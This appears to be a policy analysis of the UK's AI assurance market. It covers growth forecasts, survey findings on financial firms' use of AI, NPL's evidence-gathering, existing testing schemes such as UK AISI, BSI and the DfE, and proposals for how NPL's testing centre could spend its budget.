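Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* identified four barriers that kept the market smaller than it could be: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failure. An information asymmetry arises, for example, when a buyer can't tell a careful audit from a careless one and so won't pay extra for the careful one. A positive externality arises when a firm pays to develop a new test and its competitors then learn from it for free. These two barriers are the most relevant to a measurement institute, which can publish methods that anyone may use and that make careless work easier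 to spot.

### Why the forecast nearly tripled

DSIT said in 2024 that the market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035. In the 2025 roadmap, the UK Government raised the figure to £18.8 billion. The estimate of the current market had not changed, so the difference comes from assumptions about the future.

For the lower figure, Frontier Economics assumed that the market would keep growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the barriers remained. Going from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £6.53 billion in 2035 requires growth of about 18% a year. The higher figure, £18.8 billion, requires about 30% a year, and the government made it conditional on removing barriers to the wider adoption of AI, since wider adoption would mean more AI to check. The roadmap gives no calculation for the higher figure, so readers can't tell how much of the extra growth depends on better assurance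 and how much on businesses buying more AI.

The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, had earlier published other analysts' claim that UK firms working on AI safety, security and reliability could unlock more than £18 billion a year by 2030. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the dates are five years apart.

Even the present gap between supply and demand is very uncertain. DSIT estimated that customers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than assurance firms earn. The size of the market is also a poor measure of how well people can test AI. If NPL published a free test that replaced a hundred expensive private ones, spending on assurance might fall while testing improved.

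### The roadmap's four barriers

For the roadmap, DSIT drew on the same economic analysis and on roundtables with industry, regulators and the bodies responsible for standards and accreditation. It held a separate roundtable with assurance providers about the skills auditors need, and commissioned research on those skills from the Alan Turing Institute. It did not say how many people took part or how it had selected them. DSIT identified four barriers:

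- **Quality:** Buyers cannot easily judge assurance services or the certificates that some assurance workers hold. Technical standards for AI are still developing, so it is unclear what an assurance firm should check against.
- **Skills:** Assurance firms struggle to hire people who understand machine learning, law, governance and standards. They mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use.
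- **Information access:** Clients may refuse to show an assurance firm their training data or models because they want to protect commercial secrets. They may also share too much, since nobody has agreed on what the firm needs to see.
- **Innovation:** AI is developing faster than the methods for checking it, and new methods need input from many kinds of expert, including AI developers.

Assurance providers have a reason to stress some of these barriers more than others, because it is easier for them to complain about secretive clients than about their own methods. But DSIT evidently did more than repeat what they had told it, since it put the doubtful quality of their services first.

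In the roadmap, DSIT wrote that as many as 38% of AI governance tools "may utilise metrics that could result in harm", citing the World Privacy Forum. In 2024, DSIT had described the same finding as covering tools that mention, recommend or incorporate problematic metrics. A tool can mention a bad metric without using it, so the share of tools that would mislead a buyer could be well below 38%.

How much the information barrier matters depends on what the assurance firm wants to know. NPL could measure the error rates of facial recognition software without seeing inside it, but an auditor who wants to know why a system makes more mistakes with one group may need the training data. DSIT recognised this and described levels of access that range from reading the documents to inspecting the model's inner workings. The barrier has persisted. techUK's *One year on*, an event programme about progress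 since the roadmap, included a session on what good information sharing looks like and what still hinders it.

The market study found that demand was strongest in risk-sensitive sectors that already have assurance procedures. Defence fits that description, but it has similar problems. techUK's *Growing the UK’s AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) introduces an interview study by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security and Imperial College London, which found that several factors limit both the supply of and demand for assurance.

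### What financial firms know about the AI they buy

The most detailed figures on buyers come from finance. In October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which both regulate financial firms, published the results of their fourth AI survey in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). The survey was voluntary, and *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026), a post for the law firm Burges Salmon, encouraged all firms to complete it by 31 July. *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (DIGIT, 2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and that 105 of them completed the full version.

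Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material (the most important ones). In 2024, the shares were 33% and 35%. The regulators warned that differences in who responded and what the survey covered limit comparisons between years, so the rise from 35% to 53% may partly reflect a different set of firms. The percentages are also shares of systems rather than firms, so one bank with 300 systems affects them as much as 100 small firms with three each.

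Only 24% of firms said they understood their bought-in systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times.

The respondents weren't a random sample, and the true share is probably lower than 24%. A firm that keeps good records of its AI will find a long questionnaire easier to complete, and few firms want to tell their regulator that they don't understand their own systems. Even a random sample would have a margin of error of six to eight points either way, depending on whether all 196 firms answered the question or only the 105.

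A small insurer would waste money if it repeated every test that a competent supplier had already run, but it does need to know whether the supplier's results apply to its own customers. Among respondents, 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on using outside AI, and 40% named information security and operational resilience.

Internal checks were also patchy. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had a firm-wide AI policy or set of principles, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and about half reported periodic reviews. It is unclear from the figures whether the rest lacked a workable method, the budget or the wish to check. NPL would need to know, because a new method would help only the firms that lacked one.

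These firms may soon have more need for tests of agents, which the international network's guide does not cover. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents and 46% had agents that could act within set rules, but only 2% gave them broad autonomy.

Some participants at the Bank of England's roundtables with industry said a lack of common expectations slows purchases. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that AI suppliers varied in how well they understood the rules that financial firms must follow, and that this delayed contracts. Several participants suggested that the Bank bring the two sides together to agree minimum standards for suppliers. Some thought the market would eventually produce such standards, though with drawbacks until then. Some also expected switching suppliers to become harder as agents spread through a firm's main processes,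 which makes it more important to test a system before buying it.

### The meeting at Bushy House

NPL had held its own meeting of experts at Bushy House in Teddington on 21 and 22 October 2025. NPL's *Bushy House Scientific meetings* describes the event as invitation-only and aimed at bringing together influential people from government, industry and regulators. Neither that page nor NPL's later summary gives the number of attendees. NPL asked the attendees how to measure the trustworthiness of AI and the quality of training data, which measures different sectors need, and whether non-experts can confidently interpret an AI system's output.

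In the summary, NPL reported that organisations want to adopt AI but are unsure how to evaluate it, which metrics to use and who should be accountable. It drew five principles from the discussion: measuring the real-world outcomes of whole systems, continuing to check systems after adoption, having standards that people in different professions can use, basing assurance on what a system is for and what happens if it fails, and being open about how systems work and who is accountable for them.

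The principle about outcomes would change NPL's work the most. A laboratory can test a model that looks for lung tumours by running it on stored X-rays and counting the tumours it finds. Measuring the model's effect requires finding out whether doctors who use it miss fewer tumours, and perhaps whether patients live longer. An accurate model may not improve these outcomes, because a doctor may ignore a correct warning or have no appointment free for a follow-up scan. The rail police's facial recognition trial in London showed a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness.

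Outcomes are expensive to measure. If doctors miss 10% of tumours without the tool and 8% with it, a trial would need about 3,200 patients with tumours in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the time the trial finished, the supplier might have replaced the model. A sensible compromise would be to run full trials for a few important uses and check whether a cheaper test predicts their results. If one does, buyers could rely on it for later versions of the tool, as long as somebody occasionally repeated the full trial.

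NPL described the principles as the consensus of experts, but it had chosen the experts itself, and the principles are broad enough that few people would reject them. They also don't rank one problem above another, so they give the Centre little help in deciding what to do first.

### How far NPL can trust the answers

NPL opened its call to anyone, which should have brought in people it would not have thought to invite. But respondents chose whether to take part, so NPL can't assume that a problem is as common among all organisations as it is among respondents. If 10% of AI buyers had a serious testing problem and were five times as likely as other buyers to respond, they would make up 36% of the buyers who responded.

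Assurance providers may also gain from the public support they recommend. One of the Centre's tasks is to help industry develop new assurance products, so a firm that sells bias audits has a reason to describe bias as the most urgent gap. The firm may still be right, and somebody who has spent two years failing to build a reliable test probably knows more about the difficulty than anyone else. NPL should therefore give more weight to providers' accounts of what they tried and why it failed than to their views on who should get money.

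Buyers who know little about testing pose the opposite problem. In the 2024 study, about two thirds of business leaders were unfamiliar with red teaming, and such people are unlikely to report that they can't find a good red team. The buyers who most need help may have the most trouble describing what they need, and NPL could easily mistake their silence for satisfaction.

The form's list of sectors adds a smaller bias because it leaves out the creative industries, media, sport and heritage. Answers from these fields all fall under "Other", so they will be harder to group and count. If few arrived, NPL would not know whether these fields had few problems or whether people in them thought the call wasn't meant for them.

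Still, a call for evidence can uncover problems that experiments miss. Researchers can measure only what they think to vary, such as the wording of a prompt or the number of attempts. An experiment on an X-ray tool would not reveal that a supplier's contract forbids hospitals from publishing their test results, or that a hospital has nobody free to label the images. A single credible account is enough to show that such an obstacle exists, though not how common it is.

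A call can also reveal that people in different fields share a problem. An insurer that assesses photographs of damaged cars and a museum that catalogues photographs of its collection might both want to know how much accuracy falls when the camera changes. They are unlikely to meet, but NPL could read both answers and develop one test for both. Disagreements would also be useful. If providers say they can already test for something and buyers say nobody can, then either the buyers haven't heard of the test or they don't trust its results.

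Weighting would correct some of the imbalance. If 70 providers and 30 buyers responded, and 80% of the providers but only 20% of the buyers ranked new testing tools first, the unweighted total would be 62%. Giving the two groups equal weight would lower it to 50%, and weighting them by how many organisations of each kind exist would bring it close to 20%, because buyers far outnumber providers. No choice of weights is obviously right, so NPL would do best to publish the results for each group separately.

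However, weighting cannot represent a group that did not respond, and it does not help if the buyers who responded differ from those who did not. The questions about a respondent's organisation were optional, so NPL may also lack the details it needs to calculate weights.

NPL would do more good by following up. It could ask two or three short questions of a random sample of organisations that use AI, including many that did not respond to the call, to estimate roughly how common the reported problems are. It could also ask those who sent the most promising responses for evidence, such as a test report they could not interpret or two sets of results that disagreed.

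Asking buyers more questions may not reveal what they lack if they don't know it themselves. NPL could give a few dozen buyers a realistic test report from a supplier that leaves out important details, and ask whether they would buy the system. If most said yes without asking which patients or customers the supplier had tested it on, NPL would have found a need that those buyers could not have reported.

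## Existing testing schemes and where public money could help

The UK already has several schemes for testing AI. A government institute examines the most advanced models, departments share a testing framework, the standards body BSI sells assessments to companies, and the Department for Education (DfE) plans to certify products for schools. NPL asked where public support would add value, which depends partly on what these schemes do not cover.

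### The AI Security Institute

The government set up the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023. It tests the most capable models, ideally before release, looking for dangerous capabilities and checking the safeguards meant to prevent misuse. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement on 12 October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists. In October it was evaluating several new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

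*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Developers can fix these, but the count doesn't show how many others remain, and UK AISI does not certify models as safe.

Two teams working separately could estimate how many faults remain unfound. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's faults, so its 15 are probably about half of all the faults, or about 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because some faults are hard for anyone to find.

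UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. UK AISI regained access after 17 days. Narayan told Parliament that the government had worked with the developers and the US government to keep that access.

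UK AISI also publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to become the industry standard, which would make testing cheaper for new firms. But if every laboratory used Inspect, its faults would give them all the same wrong scores. Laboratories could guard against this by occasionally repeating some tests on different software.

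### A framework for government departments

Most public bodies are more likely to buy a chatbot or a system for sorting applications than to test an unreleased model. Their shared guide is *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, which officials from across government developed. According to CDDO, they started with a workshop in March 2025 and published a trial version that June.

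The framework lists 21 qualities to check, including fairness, security, accessibility and ease of maintenance, and shows when in a project to check each one. For example, a team testing an autonomous system should run it outside the conditions it was built for and see whether it hands control to a person. Teams should test more thoroughly where mistakes would do more harm, so a tool that diagnoses illnesses needs far more testing than one that corrects typing errors.

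Some of the framework's sample results show where a metrologist could help. In one, a model scores 92% against a target of 90%. By the usual formula, the team would need about 700 test cases for the 95% confidence interval around that score to exclude 90%. In another, a model misses 5% of the cases it should catch in one group of people and 9% in another. To be reasonably confident that the gap was not due to chance, the team would need about 310 such cases from each group, which a small department may not have.

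The framework is meant as a minimum baseline, "not a checklist or a rigid standard". Departments can adapt it, so two could both follow it and run quite different tests. As with tests tailored to one hospital, a supplier's good result in one department may be of little use to the next. The framework is only guidance, so it produces no scores or certificates of its own.

### BSI's assessments

BSI, the UK's national standards body, also sells certification and testing. It certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company can earn this certificate by having good procedures, but the certificate doesn't show how accurate the company's products are.

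BSI offers three other services. The AI Foundation Framework leads to a certificate and mainly concerns governance and risk management. In an AI Performance assessment, BSI checks a client's claims about a system's performance, bias and robustness. A separate version of this assessment covers large language models that a client has adapted. BSI tests these models against criteria for quality, safety and fitness for purpose.

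The two performance assessments come closest to what a hospital needs, but their value depends on which claims the supplier asks BSI to check. For example, a confirmed claim about adults' X-rays would be of little use to a children's hospital.

BSI has announced on its website that iVolution earned its AI Performance verification. Announcements like this don't show how many other products failed, or how easily the successful ones passed. A buyer should ask the supplier for the full assessment.

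UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, assesses whether certifiers are competent. It is developing accreditation for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. This will help buyers trust certificates for how organisations manage AI, but an auditor who is competent to check procedures may not be competent to test X-ray tools.

These schemes are voluntary, so a supplier that expects to fail can choose not to apply. The EU has stricter rules for some products. BSI (2026) announced in March that the Dutch accreditation body had given it temporary accreditation to assess biometric AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers set the requirements for assessments under the Act, whereas suppliers have more say over what BSI checks in a voluntary assessment.

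### Products for schools

The Department for Education (DfE) is consulting on a scheme to certify the safety of educational technology and AI products in England. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reported on 10 November that the proposals cover AI tutoring tools, platforms for pupils with special educational needs, and school record systems. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) also lists filtering tools. DfE would run the scheme itself, and ministers might legally require suppliers to take part if too few joined.

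The Department for Education (DfE) already has standards for AI products in schools, set out in *Generative AI* (2025). It expanded them in January 2026 to cover cognitive development and other subjects. The new proposals would require suppliers to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

A laboratory could test a filter fairly easily by giving it 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless web pages and counting how many of each it blocks. Developmental harm, like an X-ray tool's effect on patients, is slow and expensive to measure, so DfE would probably need a cheaper test of behaviour that affects that harm. For example, testers could pose as a distressed pupil in messages to an AI tutor and record how often it suggests talking to a trusted adult.

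Suppliers may also need help interpreting the standards. *Call for Submissions* (2026), from AIEOU, an Oxford University group that studies AI in education, invited people to send in examples that illustrate the standards. A collection of these could help suppliers and assessors reach the same judgements, much as agreed examples help exam markers.

In written evidence to a parliamentary committee, EDDS Institute warned against relying on documents to show that a product is safe. It drew on its audits of ten educational platforms and called for independent checks of how systems behave. Ten platforms are too few to show how common problems are across the market, but the objection still holds, because an assessor has to use a product to find out whether it does what the supplier's safety policy says. DfE's scheme has no results yet, and its value will depend largely on how much of this kind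 of testing DfE pays for or requires.

### A published comparison from Germany

In July 2026 the Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company, published an online comparison of more than 50 language models for use in public administration. Public bodies can use it instead of each comparing models themselves. According to Bundesdruckerei's *MÖVE-Benchmark geht online* (2026), the comparison covers performance, security and democratic values, and the company worked on it with Germany's federal information security agency and a Fraunhofer research institute.

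A small council can look up a model in such a table, which is much cheaper than running its own tests, but it may take small differences in score too seriously. Suppose 50 models each answer 500 questions, and each would get 85% right in the long run. If their errors were independent, chance alone would typically put the highest score at about 89% and the lowest at about 81%. The gap would be smaller if the models tended to fail the same questions, but a council could still pay more for a model that scored higher only by chance.

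"Democratic values" is also a contested concept, so two careful laboratories might rank the same models differently. The table compares models rather than the whole systems that councils use. A table like this is probably best for ruling out unsuitable models. The council can then test two or three candidates on its own work.

### Shared measurement methods

People who want better AI testing in the UK disagree about what it most needs. NPL and techUK see better measurement as one of the main needs. In its programme for a September event, techUK argued that without common benchmarks and metrics, buyers cannot easily verify assurance firms' claims or compare one firm's with another's. If one auditor says a recruitment tool has "low bias" and another says it has "acceptable bias", an employer can't tell which result is better, or whether the auditors measured the same thing.

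The main objection is that choosing a metric is partly a political decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, makes this point in its report *Measuring Up*, which calls measuring AI governance "inherently political" (quoted in Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). If NPL picked one measure of fairness, it would be taking a side in an argument that metrology cannot settle.

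NPL could reply that it can publish methods for several measures and let others choose between them. In its facial recognition tests, it reported missed matches and false matches separately at each threshold. Police and the public can disagree about which error is worse without disputing the figures. This reply works less well when a buyer wants a single score, because somebody then has to decide how much each measure counts.

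The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants investment in shared metrics, but is mainly interested in whether oversight reduces harm. It complains that governments often count policies adopted and risk assessments completed instead. The same complaint applies to the Centre's targets, which count papers and events.

### A qualified profession

The consortium chaired by BCS focuses on the people who test AI. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026), the government launched it with BCS and hoped it would build trust in AI. Its first-year tasks are the code of ethics, skills framework and map of information needs that the roadmap promised. techUK, which leads the consortium's industry group, expects these to form the basis for professional certification, probably starting with AI auditors.

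A good method is arguably of little use without competent people to apply it. More than 12,000 people work in the UK's AI assurance industry, and techUK says practitioners are largely working out for themselves how to do the job. An untrained auditor might run a bias test correctly but not notice that a hospital's patients are much older than the people in the test data.

However, the government put off certification in its roadmap because there were too few accepted methods, and the same shortage makes it hard to examine people for a qualification. An early qualification might mostly show that somebody had learned that year's common practice.

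Supporters can answer that much of an auditor's job will stay the same as benchmarks change. An auditor will always need to ask where the data came from, recognise a conflict of interest and refuse to sign a report that hides a bad result. The consortium's decision to begin with ethics and skills is consistent with this argument. However, its code will be voluntary, so an auditor who ignores it can keep working unless buyers require auditors to follow it.

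### Independent testing by government

In his October statement, Narayan argued that the government cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products, and needs its own experts. The companies know the most about their models, but they lose money if they delay a release. For risks to national security, the government may have information it cannot share with a private tester.

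The 17-day interruption shows the main weakness of this approach, which is that even a hundred specialists cannot test an unreleased model without access to it. UK AISI also concentrates on the most advanced models, while many organisations need to check much simpler ones.

The government can reply that UK AISI's expertise remains useful even when it can't get access to a model before release. UK AISI could test the model after release, as any customer can, and advise on incidents. Narayan also announced work, involving UK AISI, on how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. But access before release still matters, because testing after release would find some dangers too late.

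Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a wider role for UK AISI, in which it would help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical national infrastructure. UKAS would then certify the firms that meet them. They argue that no other public body is better placed to help companies become trusted providers. This claim is questionable, because NPL's contract already requires it to help industry develop and validate assurance products. UK AISI knows more about frontier models and NPL knows more about measurement, so they would do better to divide the work than compete for it.

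UK AISI already gives other testers some technical help. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported in October that the institute had published guidance on gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that UK AISI should not spread its technical staff too thinly, which is a good reason to leave the testing of ordinary business software to somebody else.

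### Rules and rights of access

Some campaigners argue that better tests will achieve little unless companies have to act on the results. 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* criticised ministers for rejecting calls for clear standards for classroom technology. At the time, the government said only that it would "consider consulting" on certification for AI tools. DfE has since opened its consultation, which is closer to what the campaigners wanted because it includes the possibility of a legal requirement.

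The Ada Lovelace Institute shares some of their concerns. Horton lists five main recommendations from the Institute's report *Measuring Up*, including independent auditing and continuous monitoring, but none is a legal right for auditors to inspect AI systems. Another of the Institute's reports, *Going Pro?*, appears in techUK's list of work on professionalising AI assurance, so it is at least as relevant to the consortium's plans as to the case for regulation.

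The usual objection to binding rules is that they may lock in poor tests. If DfE required every AI tutor to pass a particular benchmark, suppliers would train their products to pass it, and small companies might leave the market because of the cost. A weak mandatory test could be worse than none if it led teachers to stop looking for problems.

This objection is weaker against rights of access. Parliament could require a company to let an approved tester examine its model, or to report a serious fault, without first deciding how to measure fairness. Police chiefs knew about bias in the national database's software for more than a year before the data protection regulator did. A duty to report test results would have prevented that delay without any new science. Such powers would still need limits to protect commercial secrets.

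The Centre cannot create legal rights, and NPL left regulation out of its call. So an assurance firm that cannot test a system because the supplier refuses access might ask NPL for a better method, even though it mostly needs a better contract or a change in the law. NPL should pass such responses to DSIT rather than treat them as research problems.

### What £2.6 million a year can pay for

If a scientist costs £120,000 a year with overheads, the Centre's entire budget would pay for about 22, leaving nothing for computing or travel. At the same rate, UK AISI's 100 specialists would cost about £12 million a year. The Centre is too small to copy UK AISI, but it can afford some of the work that earlier experiments suggest would be useful.

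The table gives rough costs for four possible projects. The unit costs are invented, but they show which projects are within reach:

| Project | Assumptions | Cost | Share of annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set of 3,000 graded responses | Three graders, ten minutes per response, £60 an hour | £90,000 | 3% |
| Comparison of ten laboratories | Two people at each for four weeks, £2,500 per person per week | £200,000 | 8% |
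| Testing 300 school products | £10,000 per product | £3 million | 114% |
| Trial of an X-ray tool | 6,400 patients with tumours, £500 per patient | £3.2 million | 122% |

The first two projects would be easily affordable even at three times the cost. The last two would each use more than a year's budget. The trial would also be harder than its price suggests, because if one X-ray in 100 showed a tumour, the researchers would need about 640,000 X-rays to find enough patients.

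This suggests the Centre should develop tests and leave most routine testing to others. It could design a test for AI tutors, for example, and DfE or the suppliers could pay to run it. For large trials, the Centre could advise on the measurements while a health research funder covered the patient costs.

Writing a standard costs much less than checking whether products meet it. Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026) reported that the DfE had hired a consultancy to write national standards for how teachers should use AI. The £300,000 contract equals about six weeks of the Centre's budget. If public bodies fund standards but not the tests for them, they will get more documents of the kind the EDDS Institute complained about.

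The government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund might pay for some of the testing. techUK's September event included a session on what the Fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", which suggests that outside organisations may still be able to apply, although the government had promised the first round for the spring. If so, the Centre could use the answers to its call to advise on which projects to fund.

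### Checking the testers

The Centre could also find out how good the assurance firms are, which neither the firms nor UK AISI has much reason to do. Medical laboratories already take part in similar exercises. An organiser who knows roughly what the answer should be sends each laboratory the same blood sample and compares the results.

For AI, NPL could build a recruitment tool with known faults, such as a tendency to reject people with gaps in their employment. It would give 20 assurance firms the tool, the same documents and the same amount of time, and count how many of the faults each firm found. The tool should also include a few suspicious-looking but harmless features, to identify firms that report everything as a fault.

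Small exercises could be misleading. NPL would need about 40 faults to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a firm that finds 80% of faults from one that finds half, if it treated the two firms' results as independent. It could spread the faults over several tools, since a single tool with 40 faults would look unrealistic. Some of the faults should come from real systems, because firms might be good at finding the kinds NPL thinks to plant and poor at finding others.

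A single firm would struggle to organise this, because competitors would not trust it with their results. UK AISI could do it, but it would have to take people away from testing frontier models. NPL is independent of AI developers and has experience comparing laboratories, though it would need to keep its commercial testing staff out of the exercise.

The results would also help supporters of the other three approaches. BCS could see whether trained auditors find more faults, UKAS would have evidence of competence beyond paperwork, and lawmakers could judge whether any firms are good enough to carry out mandatory checks. If most firms missed most of the faults, mandatory checks would be premature, and the Centre would know which methods to work on.

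The weakest firms would probably refuse to take part, so the average result would make the industry look better than it is. NPL could publish the names of participating firms but keep their individual scores private at first, which would encourage more firms to join. Government departments could then ask any firm bidding for assurance work to show its score.
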